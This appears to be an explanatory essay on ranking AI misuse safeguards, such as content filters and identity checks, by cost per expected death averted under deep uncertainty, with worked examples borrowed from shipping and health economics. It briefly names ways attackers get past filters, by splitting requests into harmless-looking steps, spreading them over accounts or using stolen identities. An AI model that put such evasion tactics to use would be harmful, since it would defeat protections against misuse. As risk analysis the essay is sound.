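# Ranking AI safeguards by cost-effectiveness when the risks are deeply uncertain

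## What cost per unit of risk removed measures

Ranking AI safeguards by cost-effectiveness means ordering them by what each costs per unit of risk it removes. A safeguard is a measure that makes an AI system harder to misuse, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers or an identity check. Developers decide which safeguards to build and how far to take them, and regulators decide which to require. Both have limited money and staff, and most safeguards also get in the way of people who mean no harm, so it would help to know where a dollar prevents the most damage. But the ranking depends on quantities nobody has measured well, such as how many people seriously try to misuse an AI system and how many of them would get past a given safeguard. Equally reasonable guesses about these quantities can put different safeguards first.

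### Kinds of safeguard

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts safeguards against biological misuse into five groups by what they do. The Forum is an industry body whose members build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The same groups work fairly well for other kinds of misuse.

A developer can limit what the model is able to do, for example by deleting detailed protocols for engineering pathogens from the training text. It can shape the model's behaviour by training it to refuse requests for help with a weapon. It can monitor requests and answers with a content filter, a second program that scores each one and blocks those that look dangerous. It can control access with identity checks, which require users to prove who they are before they reach certain capabilities. It can also help outsiders defend themselves,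 for example by telling a government what it learns about a threat.

Content filters and identity checks may stop different people. A filter stops a novice who asks a plain question. A more skilled attacker can get around it by splitting the request into harmless-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts, and the Forum lists both as weaknesses of filters.

### Expected harm and risk removed

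To say how much risk a safeguard removes, one first needs a measure of risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use a product of three terms that is standard in other dangerous industries:

expected annual harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The base rate is the number of serious attempts per year before any safeguard acts. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 20 attempts a year, that each has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding, and that a success kills 500 people. Expected harm is then 10 deaths a year. This is an average, since nobody dies in about 98 years out of 100 and about 500 people die in each of the other two. Because attackers differ, a careful analyst calculates expected harm for each group and adds the results. The skill mix is the split of expected harm between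 novices and skilled attackers.

Risk removed is expected annual harm without the safeguard minus expected annual harm with it. Two things eat into it. Some attackers get past the safeguard, and the chance of that is the bypass probability. Others run into it, give up, and find equally good help somewhere else, perhaps from another company's model; the name for this is substitution. For a safeguard that works only by blocking, and a single group of attackers,

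risk removed = expected annual harm × (1 − bypass probability) × (1 − share of blocked attackers who substitute)

If 10 deaths a year are expected without the safeguard, attackers have a 30% chance of bypassing it, and half of those blocked go elsewhere, the safeguard removes 3.5 expected deaths a year. An estimate based on the bypass probability alone would be 7.

### What counts as cost

The costs that appear in the developer's financial accounts are the easiest to count. A filter uses computing power for every exchange it reads, and it delays the answer. Staff have to review flagged user accounts and handle appeals. One-off spending, such as the cost of building the filter, has to be spread over the years the filter will be used to give an annual figure.

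The losses to legitimate users are harder to count. The Frontier Model Forum notes that filters can block many genuine scientific queries by mistake and that credential checks can exclude people who are entitled to access. Removing dangerous biology from the training data also affects legitimate users, because the same knowledge helps with vaccines. Some customers will give up the service rather than hand over a passport, and the developer will lose their business.

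The ranking depends on whose costs are counted. When a model refuses to answer a biologist's question, the biologist bears a loss that doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. A company that counts only its own spending and a regulator that counts everyone's losses can therefore use the same risk estimates and still disagree about which safeguard costs less per unit of risk removed.

### Two ratios and a difference

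Once there is a figure for cost and one for risk removed, there are three common ways to combine them.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratio | cost ÷ risk removed | Where does a limited budget go furthest? |
| Incremental ratio | extra cost ÷ extra risk removed | Is the next step up worth taking? |
| Net benefit | (value per unit of risk × risk removed) − cost | Is this worth doing, and which rival does the most good? |

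Cost per unit of risk removed usually means the average ratio, and the natural unit for misuse that kills is dollars per expected death averted. Ranking options by this ratio and buying from the top until the money runs out works well when the options are small and do not overlap, but safeguards do overlap. If a filter already stops most novices, identity checks added on top remove less risk than they would alone, because fewer novices are left to stop. The average ratio for identity checks is calculated as if the filter did not exist, so it makes them look too cost-effective. The incremental ratio corrects this by dividing the extra cost of having both safeguards, rather than the filter alone, by the extra risk removed.

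Calculating net benefit also requires a monetary value for each unit of risk removed. Without one, there is no way to tell whether even the top-ranked safeguard is worth its cost, though many people dislike putting a price on a life.

### How shipping does it

Shipping regulators have used rankings of this kind for decades. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes the rules for shipping, has a procedure called Formal Safety Assessment. According to the IMO's *Formal Safety Assessment*, the procedure grew partly out of the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, when an explosion on a North Sea oil platform killed 167 people. The United Kingdom brought the idea to the IMO in 1993, and the IMO approved guidelines in 2002. In five steps, analysts identify hazards, estimate the risk, devise options for controlling it, compare the options' costs and benefits,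 and recommend what to adopt.

In the fourth step, analysts calculate two figures for each option. The gross cost of averting a fatality is the option's cost divided by the fall in expected deaths, which is the same as the average ratio. For the net cost, they subtract economic benefits, such as less damage to ships and cargo, from the option's cost before dividing. An option passes if its figure falls below a set limit. The limit was long $3 million per fatality. In *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024), Germany and the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members inspect and certify ships, proposed raising it to $8.7 million.

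IACS's *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026) counts more than 15 studies submitted so far, on subjects from bulk carriers to fires on container ships. It credits the bulk-carrier studies of the 2000s with making those ships safer, and cites later submissions by France, Germany and others which found that risk had fallen as the studies predicted. IACS advocates the method, so its praise is weaker evidence than a neutral party's would be. Checking the predictions was possible only because ships sink often enough to leave a record. For AI, Murray and colleagues report very little data on harm directly attributable to AI systems, which makes their own risk models hard to test.

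Kontovas and Psaraftis (2009) reviewed the method critically in *Formal safety assessment: a critical review* and proposed improvements. *Formal Safety Assessment: an updated review* (2012) attributed the method's remaining deficiencies partly to analysts applying it wrongly and partly to the method itself.

The ratios ignore scale. Germany and IACS warn that ranking by them favours options with little potential to reduce risk. Take two invented fire-safety measures for a fleet. An alarm costs $100,000 and averts 0.1 expected deaths, or $1 million per death averted. A sprinkler system costs $6 million and averts 3 expected deaths, or $2 million per death averted. The alarm has the better ratio. But if averting a death is worth $3 million, the alarm has a net benefit of $200,000 and the sprinklers $3 million, so the sprinklers are the better choice if only one measure can be installed. The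 incremental ratio also favours the sprinklers, because choosing them over the alarm costs about $2.03 million for each further death averted, well under the $3 million limit.

An analyst can make a favoured option's net cost look better by crediting it with more economic benefits than its rivals, and each benefit included adds uncertainty. So the guideline text in the submission from Germany and IACS recommends looking at the gross cost first. Net cost can also rank measures wrongly when it is negative. Suppose two measures each cost $1 million and each save $2 million in damage, but one averts one expected death and the other averts a tenth of one. Their net costs are minus $1 million and minus $10 million per death averted, so the measure that saves fewer lives looks better.

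Shipping analysts also try to show how certain their figures are. In an uncertainty analysis of measures against ship fires, the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) reported a mean alongside each single-value result, gave the confidence that the result would stay below the cut-off, and tabulated changes in the conclusions about the measures. This works when analysts can agree on a probability distribution for each input.

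### Deep uncertainty and rank reversal

A casino knows the odds at roulette, even though it can't predict where the ball will land. An insurer pricing car accidents knows its odds nearly as well. In both cases people agree on the probabilities, so two competent people would calculate expected harm the same way.

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes gave the usual definition of deep uncertainty in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a book on long-term policy analysis. Uncertainty is deep when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that describes the situation, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the possible outcomes. Any one of these is enough. A wide range of possible outcomes does not by itself make uncertainty deep, because people who accept the same wide distribution can still compute the same average.

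AI misuse meets all three conditions for deep uncertainty. Experts can disagree about the model, such as whether a barrier would stop an attacker permanently or only delay him by two weeks. They can disagree about the probabilities, because catastrophic attacks are too rare to provide reliable frequencies. They can also disagree about values, such as how many refused questions from vaccine researchers would be acceptable in exchange for a slightly smaller chance of an epidemic.

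A rank reversal happens when a change in an uncertain assumption, or in the rule for choosing, changes which safeguard comes first. In the earlier example, the alarm comes first if the fleet's owner uses the average ratio, but the sprinklers come first if the owner uses net benefit. The net benefit ranking also reverses, putting the alarm first, if the owner values a death averted at $1.5 million instead of $3 million. Textbooks on multi-criteria scoring use the same name for a different effect, in which adding or dropping one option flips the order of two others even though nobody has changed their mind about either.

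Parties who disagree about the numbers can still agree on which safeguard to install if one removes more risk at less cost under every plausible assumption. Deep uncertainty is a practical problem only when the ranking depends on which plausible assumptions are used.

### What AI developers do at present

Frontier developers do not publish such rankings, and their procedures mostly do not require them. Their safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle severe risks, rely on capability thresholds. The developer tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as giving real help to someone trying to make biological weapons, and if it can, the developer applies a prescribed set of safeguards. Murray and colleagues object that these frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do but not for the risk itself, which also depends on who the attackers are and what they target.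 They contrast this with aviation, where the American regulator requires that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

Developers can use a threshold to decide when to add protection, but not to choose between two kinds of protection, because the procedure doesn't estimate how much harm either would prevent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds more generally that practices at frontier developers often fit poorly with established risk management, and that most AI-specific standards predate general-purpose models.

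Some of what a ranking needs already exists. Researchers have built quantitative models of AI-assisted cyber and biological attacks, and running such a model with and without a safeguard would give an estimate of how much risk the safeguard removes. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a way to estimate how safeguards affect attackers. Testers attack a developer's safeguards, record how much effort it takes to defeat them, and feed the result into a model of how far that effort would deter real attackers. The aim is to show that risk stays below a level fixed beforehand. Two sets of safeguards could both meet that threshold even if one cost ten times as much as the other.

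Costs are the least developed part of the measure. The Frontier Model Forum describes many of them but gives no figures. It also declines to recommend a best combination of safeguards, saying that research into how well each one resists attack is still under way.

### Six views on how to choose

People who accept all of this still disagree about what a developer or regulator should do when the order of two safeguards depends on a guess. Some would rank the safeguards by expected value, using the best available probabilities however rough they are. Others would correct the estimates first, since the option at the top of a noisy list has probably been overestimated. A third group would put one safeguard above another only where it dominates, meaning that every decision-maker in some broad class would prefer it. Advocates of robust choice look for an option that performs tolerably well across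 many scenarios, rather than the best option under the most likely assumptions. Some philosophers and decision theorists think that when the evidence supports only a range of probabilities, some pairs of safeguards have no ranking. Others would spend the next dollar on finding out which assumption is true whenever the answer could change the choice and is worth more than the delay.

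## How a ranking of two safeguards reverses

A small example with invented numbers shows how the ranking of two safeguards can depend on a guess. An AI developer has the staff to install one new safeguard this year and must choose between a content filter and identity checks. Developers already use both kinds. OpenAI, for example, uses automated blocks on sensitive requests and also offers Trusted Access, a scheme in which security professionals and biologists can apply for approval and then face fewer obstacles.

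The filter costs $200 million a year. Novices get past it with probability 0.1, and skilled attackers get past it with probability 0.8 because they can disguise their requests. Identity checks cost $300 million a year. Both groups get past them with probability 0.4, since a stolen identity works equally well for either group.

### The calculation

With more than one group of attackers, the formula for risk removed becomes a sum:

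risk removed = sum over groups of [expected harm from the group × (1 − bypass probability) × (1 − substitution)]

Substitution is zero in both groups to begin with.

In the ordinary state, one of the two possible worlds in the example, novices cause 80 expected deaths a year and skilled attackers cause 20.

Filter: 80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.2 = 76 deaths averted

Identity checks: 80 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.6 = 60 deaths averted

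The filter therefore costs $2.63 million per expected death averted, compared with $5 million for the checks. It also removes more risk for less money, so in this state it ranks first on any sensible measure.

The formula assumes that everyone in a group has the same chance of getting through and that a blocked attacker who finds no substitute does no harm. It also assumes that the same number of people try with or without a safeguard, so it leaves out any benefit from deterrence. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) likewise assumes a fixed number of attempts a year, but in its model the chance of success depends on how much time an attacker puts in.

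### Finding the reversal points

A reversal point is the value of an uncertain assumption at which the two safeguards tie. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, calls this a switching value and requires analysts to calculate it for at least their preferred option. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) shows how to find it by writing the result as an equation in the uncertain quantity, setting the result equal to the break-even value, and solving. Trial and error in a spreadsheet also works. Once the developer knows the reversal point, it only has to judge which side of that point the true value is on, without needing an exact figure.

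The checks cost 1.5 times as much as the filter, so they rank first on the average ratio only if they remove more than 1.5 times as much risk. They remove 60 in the ordinary state, so the filter ranks first as long as it removes more than 40.

The first factor that can reverse the ranking is the skill mix. Suppose total harm stays at 100 deaths and novices cause a share *n* of it. The checks prevent 60 deaths whatever *n* is, because they stop both groups equally well. The filter prevents 90*n* + 20(1 − *n*) = 20 + 70*n* deaths. The two safeguards rank equally when the filter prevents 40 deaths, which happens at *n* = 0.286, so the checks rank first if novices cause less than 29% of the harm.

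*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, which show no uniform pattern in whether AI helps low-skill or high-skill attackers more. A developer therefore can't settle the ranking by assuming that AI mostly helps beginners.

The 29% also depends on the filter being weak against skilled attackers and the checks being equally good against everyone. One published model assumes instead that the filter works better against skilled attackers and that access controls work worse against them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much AI-enabled cyber harm remains under different conditions of release. Filtering leaves 60% of the harm from the least skilled attackers and 45% of the harm from the most skilled, while restricting access to vetted users leaves 0.1% and 9% respectively.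 At the costs in the example, vetted access would rank first whatever the skill mix, because even against the most skilled attackers it removes about 1.65 times as much harm as the filter. Anterola and colleagues chose these percentages to illustrate a method, and their vetted access includes monitoring as well as identity checks, so the figures are not evidence that real identity checks are better than filtering. But they illustrate that the skill mix can change the ranking only if one safeguard is more cost-effective against less skilled attackers and the other is more cost-effective against more skilled ones.

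With the skill mix back at 80 and 20, and a probability *b* that a novice bypasses the filter, the filter removes 80(1 − *b*) + 4. This falls to 40 when *b* is 0.55. That is far above 0.1, but novices copying a working trick from a forum may be enough to raise *b* that much.

Improving the checks cannot reverse the ranking in this state. Even perfect checks, which would avert all 100 deaths, would cost $3 million per death averted, compared with $2.63 million for the filter.

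For substitution, suppose that a share *s* of blocked novices find equal help elsewhere and no skilled attackers do. That could happen if many other models can answer a beginner's questions but only this one can answer an expert's. The filter now removes 72(1 − *s*) + 4 and the checks remove 48(1 − *s*) + 12. They tie when

48(1 − *s*) + 12 = 1.5 × [72(1 − *s*) + 4]

which gives *s* = 0.9. The checks come first if more than 90% of blocked novices go elsewhere. By then neither safeguard is much use. At the tie the filter averts 11.2 deaths and the checks 16.8, and each costs nearly $18 million per death averted.

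The ranking would also reverse if the filter's annual cost rose from $200 million to more than $380 million. This could happen without any extra spending if the developer began to count losses to legitimate users as a cost. In the system card for its GPT-5.6 models (2026), OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and acknowledges that they can create friction for benign users. In the example, losses of $180 million a year from such friction would make the filter and the checks equally cost-effective, provided that the checks caused none.

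These reversal points all apply to the average ratio. On net benefit, with a death averted valued at $10 million, the checks rank first if novices cause less than 43% of the harm or bypass the filter more than 42.5% of the time. Substitution by novices alone never reverses the net benefit order. Even if every blocked novice went elsewhere, both safeguards would have a negative net benefit, and the filter's loss would be smaller. Two analysts who agree on every assumption can therefore report different reversal points if they use different measures.

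### Changing several assumptions at once

Each point above was worked out with everything else held fixed. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) explains that analysts like this method because, if only one input changes, any change in the result must come from that input. But with ten uncertain inputs, the method leaves more than 99.75% of the space of possible combinations unexplored. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, reviewed more than 100 papers on valuing investments and found that most relied too heavily on one-at-a-time tests. They point out that such tests miss joint effects even in a formula as simple as quantity times price.

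Risk removed is a similar product. Suppose three values differ from the ordinary state, each well short of its reversal point: novices cause 50% of the harm instead of 80%, they bypass the filter with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, and half of the blocked novices find help elsewhere instead of none.

| What changes | Filter, $M per death averted | Identity checks, $M per death averted |
|---|---|---|
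| Nothing | 2.63 | 5.00 |
| Skill mix | 3.64 | 5.00 |
| Novice bypass | 3.33 | 5.00 |
| Novice substitution | 5.00 | 8.33 |
| Skill mix and bypass | 4.44 | 5.00 |
| Skill mix and substitution | 6.15 | 6.67 |
| Bypass and substitution | 6.25 | 8.33 |
| All three | 7.27 | 6.67 |

The filter still ranks first under any one or two of the changes, and falls to second only when all three happen together. An analyst who tested the assumptions one or two at a time would have concluded that the ranking was robust.

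A little algebra shows why. Write *N* for the harm from novices and *S* for the harm from skilled attackers. The filter comes first when 1.5 times the risk it removes is more than the checks remove:

1.5 × [*N*(1 − *b*)(1 − *s*) + 0.2*S*] > 0.6*N*(1 − *s*) + 0.6*S*

Collecting terms and dividing by 0.3*S* gives

(*N* ÷ *S*) × (1 − *s*) × (3 − 5*b*) > 1

In the ordinary state the left side is 4 × 1 × 2.5, or 10, so the filter has a tenfold margin. A change to one assumption would have to divide the left side by 10 to use up that margin, which is why the reversal points looked so far away. The three milder changes divide it by 4, by 2 and by about 1.7. Together they divide it by more than 13, to 0.75.

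### When the number of attempts matters

The inequality depends on the ratio of novice harm to skilled harm, not on the total. If both groups made ten times as many attempts, the filter would avert 760 deaths at $263,000 each, and the checks would avert 600 at $500,000 each. Both safeguards would be ten times as cost-effective, and the filter would still rank first. Substitution at an equal rate in both groups doesn't change the ranking either. If half of all blocked attackers went elsewhere, the cost per death averted would be $5.26 million for the filter and $10 million for the checks.

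Anterola and colleagues vary the yearly cost of cybercrime without AI from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the order of their release conditions never changes. Publishing the model for anyone to download always adds the most harm, followed by open access over the internet, filtered access, vetted access and internal use only. The order had to stay the same because their calculation multiplies every figure by the same number. The result therefore shows that uncertainty about the base rate need not change a ranking, but it doesn't test whether the ranking is right.

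There are several situations, though, in which the base rate does matter.

A ranking can reverse when the two safeguards act on different pathways, meaning different routes to harm. In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, Stewart and Mueller (2013) observe that hardened cockpit doors may stop hijackers but contribute little against explosives. Whether the doors rank above bomb-sniffing dogs therefore depends on how common hijackings are relative to bombings. In the AI example, suppose that the filter covered only requests about biology and the identity checks covered only a hacking tool, while each safeguard's cost and deaths averted (76 for the filter and 60 for the checks) stayed the same. If attempts to misuse the hacking tool then rose by more than 90% while biological attempts stayed level, the checks would rank first.

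The base rate also matters if costs rise with the number of attempts. Suppose that half of the filter's $200 million pays for staff who review suspicious requests, and that this half grows in proportion to attempts while the cost of the checks stays fixed. At 2.8 times as many attempts, the filter costs $380 million and is only as cost-effective as the checks. Beyond that point, it is less cost-effective.

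A third case is the choice between a safeguard and none. Stewart and Mueller studied measures to stop hijackers from seizing an airliner and crashing it into a target. Nobody knew the probability of an attack that would otherwise succeed, so they calculated how high it would have to be for each measure to pay for itself. Secondary barriers, which block the way to the cockpit while its door is open, pay for themselves if the chance of such an attack is above 0.5% a year, or one attack every 200 years. Arming pilots pays for itself above 2% a year. Air marshals, who cost $1.2 billion a year, would pay for themselves only if there were more than two such attacks a year. The attack rate determines how many of these measures are worth paying for, but doesn't affect which one gives the most protection per dollar.

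By the same calculation, with the ordinary skill mix and $10 million per death averted, the filter is worth its cost if attackers would otherwise cause more than about 26 expected deaths a year, and the checks are worth theirs if that number is above 50. If it were 20 instead of 100, the developer should install neither, though the filter would still have the better cost-effectiveness ratio.

The base rate can also affect which of two safeguards has the higher net benefit, even when both are worth their cost. If novices cause 35% of 100 expected deaths, the checks have a net benefit of $300 million and the filter $245 million. If the number of attempts is halved, the checks only break even, while the filter still has a net benefit of $22.5 million. The checks remove more risk but cost $100 million more, and with fewer attempts to stop, the extra protection is no longer worth the extra cost.

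### The ordinary state and the severe state

The cases so far altered one or more assumptions of the ordinary state, but the developer also has to consider that the world may differ from it in several respects at once. In the severe state, novices cause 20 expected deaths a year and skilled attackers cause 980, which might happen if the model gives trained scientists the one piece of help they lacked. The developer puts the chance of the severe state at 30%. Costs and bypass probabilities are the same in both states, and nobody substitutes.

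| | Ordinary state | Severe state |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the state | 70% | 30% |
| Expected deaths a year from novices | 80 | 20 |
| Expected deaths a year from skilled attackers | 20 | 980 |
| Deaths averted by the filter | 76 | 214 |
| Deaths averted by identity checks | 60 | 600 |
| Filter, cost per death averted | $2.63M | $0.93M |
| Identity checks, cost per death averted | $5.00M | $0.50M |
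| Filter, net benefit | $560M | $1,940M |
| Identity checks, net benefit | $300M | $5,700M |

In the severe state, the filter averts 18 deaths caused by novices and 196 caused by skilled attackers. The checks avert 12 caused by novices and 588 caused by skilled attackers, and now rank first on both the average ratio and net benefit.

Total harm is ten times larger in the severe state than in the ordinary state, and the novices' share of it falls from 80% to 2%. Only the fall in the novices' share reverses the ranking, because it takes the share far below 29%, the point at which the order switches. If harm had grown tenfold with the share still at 80%, the filter would have kept its lead. The growth in harm does affect how much is at stake in the choice. The filter's advantage in the ordinary state is $260 million a year, while the checks' advantage in the severe state is $3,760 million a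 year.

The net benefits are calculated at $10 million per death averted. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. This value hardly affects the ranking within either state. In the ordinary state, the filter averts more deaths for less money, so it ranks first at any value. In the severe state, the checks avert 386 more deaths for an extra $100 million, so they rank first at any value above about $260,000.

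The developer's 30% estimate for the chance of the severe state is harder to defend. The developer can't derive it from any record of past attacks, and couldn't point to a mistake in a colleague's estimate of 3%.

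## The view that expected value should settle the ranking

On this view, the developer should install the safeguard with the highest expected net benefit. To calculate this, multiply a safeguard's net benefit in each possible state of the world by the developer's best estimate of that state's probability, then add the results. Uncertainty about those probabilities is a reason to do research, but not to choose differently.

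Filter: 0.7 × $560M + 0.3 × $1,940M = $974M a year

Identity checks: 0.7 × $300M + 0.3 × $5,700M = $1,920M a year

The checks rank first in expected value by nearly $1 billion a year, even though there is a 70% chance that the filter is the better safeguard. This is because installing the checks by mistake would cost only $260 million a year, while the mistake of installing the filter in the severe state would cost $3,760 million a year.

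Suppose a regulator faces 100 unrelated choices with these same odds and payoffs. If it always picks the option with the higher expected value, it gets about $192 billion of net benefit a year, compared with about $97 billion if it always picks the option that is more likely to be better, even though the expected-value rule picks the worse option about 70 times. Griffin (2010), in *Dealing with uncertainty in the economic evaluation of health care technologies*, makes the general point for health services that funding the treatments with the highest expected net benefit will sometimes be a mistake, but any other use of the money would produce less health in expectation.

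### The irrelevance of inference

Health economists developed this view as an alternative to the significance tests that medical researchers use to judge whether a new treatment works. The best-known argument for it is Karl Claxton's *The irrelevance of inference* (1999), where "inference" refers to these tests.

The blog post *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* (2020) explains that a health service wants to get as much health as possible from a limited budget. It therefore compares treatments by net benefit, using health gained where a ranking of safeguards would use risk removed.

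A statistician would test whether the new treatment's net benefit is higher than the old one's, and would keep the old treatment unless the difference was significant. Claxton objects, first, that patients need one treatment or the other in the meantime, so not adopting the new one is a decision to keep using the old one. Second, a unit of net benefit lost by wrongly keeping the old treatment matters as much as a unit lost by wrongly adopting the new one. Third, it doesn't matter which treatment came first. Switching therefore shouldn't require stronger proof than staying, and the health service should choose the treatment with the higher mean net benefit, whether or not the difference is significant.

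Suppose a developer estimates that upgrading its filter would bring a net gain of $10 million a year, with a standard error of $8 million. The estimate is 1.25 standard errors above zero, short of the 1.64 needed to pass a one-sided test at the usual 5% level. A developer that requires statistical significance would therefore reject the upgrade and give up an expected $10 million a year.

*A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* adds that the mistake such tests guard against is often harmless, because if two treatments are equally good, it makes no difference which one is chosen.

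Waiting for statistical significance can be very harmful. *Decision curve analysis*, on models that predict patients' medical risks, finds that requiring significance would sometimes take samples in the millions and delay better care. It compares the problem to a statistician choosing between two bus routes, who should take the one that looks better on current evidence and record more journey times for the next trip. An AI developer would wait even longer, because catastrophic misuse is too rare to provide a sample of that size.

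Claxton's first premise, that the choice can't wait, needs care when applied to safeguards. Griffin points out that an analysis should include the cost of reversing a decision when new evidence arrives. If the developer builds an identity-check system and then learns that it is in the ordinary state, it can't recover the construction cost. Installing the checks later is a separate option with its own expected net benefit, and the developer should compare it with installing them now.

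### Two ways to average a ratio

Expected net benefit is simple to calculate because the developer can average it directly across states. Cost per death averted is a ratio, and the two ways to average it can give opposite rankings.

One way is to calculate the ratio in each state and average the results:

Filter: 0.7 × $2.63M + 0.3 × $0.93M = $2.12M per death averted

Identity checks: 0.7 × $5.00M + 0.3 × $0.50M = $3.65M per death averted

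The other is to average the deaths averted first, then divide the cost by that average. The filter averts 117.4 deaths a year on average and the checks avert 222:

Filter: $200M ÷ 117.4 = $1.70M per death averted

Identity checks: $300M ÷ 222 = $1.35M per death averted

The first method ranks the filter first, while the second correctly ranks the checks first. Over ten years, seven ordinary and three severe, the filter would cost $2 billion and avert 1,174 deaths, while the checks would cost $3 billion and avert 2,220. That is $1.70 million per death averted for the filter and $1.35 million for the checks. The first method gets the ranking wrong because it weights the ratio in each state only by that state's probability, although the checks avert ten times as many deaths in a severe year as in an ordinary one. It would rank the filter first until the chance of a severe year passed 84%. It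 also fails if a safeguard averts no deaths in some state, because the ratio in that state is infinite and so is the average.

When the developer can install only one safeguard, even a correctly averaged ratio can favour the wrong one, as it did with the ship alarm and the sprinklers. Suppose the chance of the severe state is 10%. The filter then costs $2.23 million per expected death averted and the checks cost $2.63 million, so the filter has the better average ratio. But the checks are expected to avert 24.2 more deaths for an extra $100 million, an incremental ratio of $4.13 million per death. If averting a death is worth $10 million, the extra spending is worthwhile, and the checks have the higher expected net benefit, at $840 million against $698 million.

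The checks rank above the filter on expected net benefit once the chance of the severe state passes 6.5%, but on the average ratio only once it passes 16%. Between those figures, a developer that ranks by the average ratio will wrongly install the filter.

### The probability of being best

The worked example has only two possible states, but real models have many uncertain inputs, so analysts use simulation. A computer draws a value for each input from its probability distribution (for example, 34 attempts a year and a bypass probability of 0.17) and calculates every option's net benefit from those values. It repeats this thousands of times. The average of an option's results is its expected net benefit, and the share of runs in which it ranks first is its probability of being best.

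That probability can depend on how much removing a unit of risk is worth. Because people disagree about that value, an acceptability curve shows an option's probability of being best at each possible value. To draw the curve, the analyst calculates the share of runs in which the option is best at $1 million per death averted, then at $2 million, and so on, and plots the results.

Ben van Hout and three colleagues introduced the cost-effectiveness acceptability curve in 1994. *25 Years of the Cost Effectiveness Acceptability Curve* (2019), from the health economics research organisation OHE, explains the problem with the earlier practice of putting a confidence interval around a cost-effectiveness ratio. When the difference in effect between two treatments might be close to zero, the ratio can jump from a huge positive number to a huge negative one, and the interval stops making sense. The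 curve avoids this problem and is easy for non-mathematicians to read. British and American health economics guidelines have since adopted it.

In the worked example, the filter's curve is at 100% when a death averted is valued below about $260,000, because the filter is then better in both states. The curve is at 70% for all higher values. A reader who took the curve as advice would install the filter and, at $10 million per death averted, lose $946 million a year in expected net benefit.

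Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher (2001), in *Representing uncertainty*, proposed the acceptability frontier as a more relevant guide to decisions. For each value placed on averting a death, the frontier shows the probability of being best only for the option with the highest expected net benefit. If the developer has to install one of the two safeguards, the frontier follows the filter's curve up to about $956,000 per death averted, then drops from 70% to 30% as it switches to the checks' curve. Just above that value, the checks are the right choice because their expected net benefit is higher, but the filter will probably turn out to have been the better safeguard.

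With two options, the one with the higher expected net benefit can be less likely to be best only if the difference between their net benefits has a skewed distribution, as it does here. With three or more, this can happen even when the distributions are symmetrical. In *Optimal Cost-Effectiveness Decisions*, Barton, Briggs and Fenwick (2008) assumed normal distributions and found that the option with the highest expected net benefit may never be the most likely to be best, whatever value the decision-maker puts on a unit of health. They concluded that acceptability curves, which plot each option's probability of being best against that value, can show how uncertain a decision is but shouldn't determine it.

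A hypothetical case shows how extra options can have this effect. Suppose three safeguards are compared across five equally likely worlds. The first has a net benefit of $10 million in every world. The other two each have a net benefit of $12 million in two worlds and nothing in the remaining three, and they never succeed in the same world. The first safeguard is the best of the three in only one world, yet its expected net benefit is $10 million, compared with $4.8 million for each of the others. In a comparison with either of the others alone, it is better in three of the five worlds.

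### Full rank probabilities

An acceptability curve shows only how often each option ranks first. In *Beyond the cost-effectiveness acceptability curve*, Epstein (2019) recommends also reporting how often each option ranks second, third and so on, which requires no new simulation. Epstein's case study compares seven treatments for severe varicose veins, valuing a year of life in full health at £20,000.

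| Treatment | Ranks first | Ranks fifth or lower | Place by mean net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 54% | 1% | 1st |
| F | 33% | 27% | 4th |
| C | 4% | 15% | 2nd |

Treatment F is a gamble because it is worse value on average than other treatments, whatever price is put on health, but ranks first in a third of the simulations. At prices above £65,000, it is the most likely to be best. Treatment C rarely ranks first, but it does reasonably well in most simulations and has the second-highest mean.

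Some analysts reduce the ranks to a single score, the average share of rivals that an option beats. F scores 66% and C scores 63%, which would put F, the gamble, ahead. Epstein rejects using the score to choose between treatments because it gives every place in the ranking the same weight, with no basis in what the decision-maker values.

Someone who will pick one option and discard the rest doesn't need the lower ranks. Epstein suggests the lower ranks are useful to a body that wants to approve several treatments or may have to fall back on its second choice. A regulator drawing up a list of acceptable safeguards would be in that position.

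### Expected loss and the penalty for uncertainty

An option's regret in a given state is the net benefit lost by choosing it instead of the best option for that state. Its expected loss is its average regret across the states, weighted by probability. The filter's expected loss is 0.3 × $3,760 million, or $1,128 million a year, and the checks' is 0.7 × $260 million, or $182 million a year. The option with the lowest expected loss is always the one with the highest expected net benefit, as *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* sets out formally.

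An expected-loss curve plots each option's expected loss against the value of a unit of risk removed. At any given value, the option to choose is the one with the lowest line. The height of that line is the expected loss from the remaining uncertainty, which is also the most it could be worth paying for perfect information. *The cost-effectiveness of a theory-based online health behaviour intervention*, a study of a programme for new university students, puts this amount at £39 per student. An acceptability curve doesn't show it, because it plots how often a choice would be wrong but not how much would be lost as a result.

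Some decision-makers want to mark an option down for being uncertain. Ades, Davies and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *Treatment recommendations based on network meta-analysis*. Network meta-analysis combines trials of different pairs of treatments so that researchers can compare all the treatments at once. Theproposed measure, loss-adjusted expected value, is a treatment's average advantage over a standard treatment minus the expected loss from choosing it over that standard.

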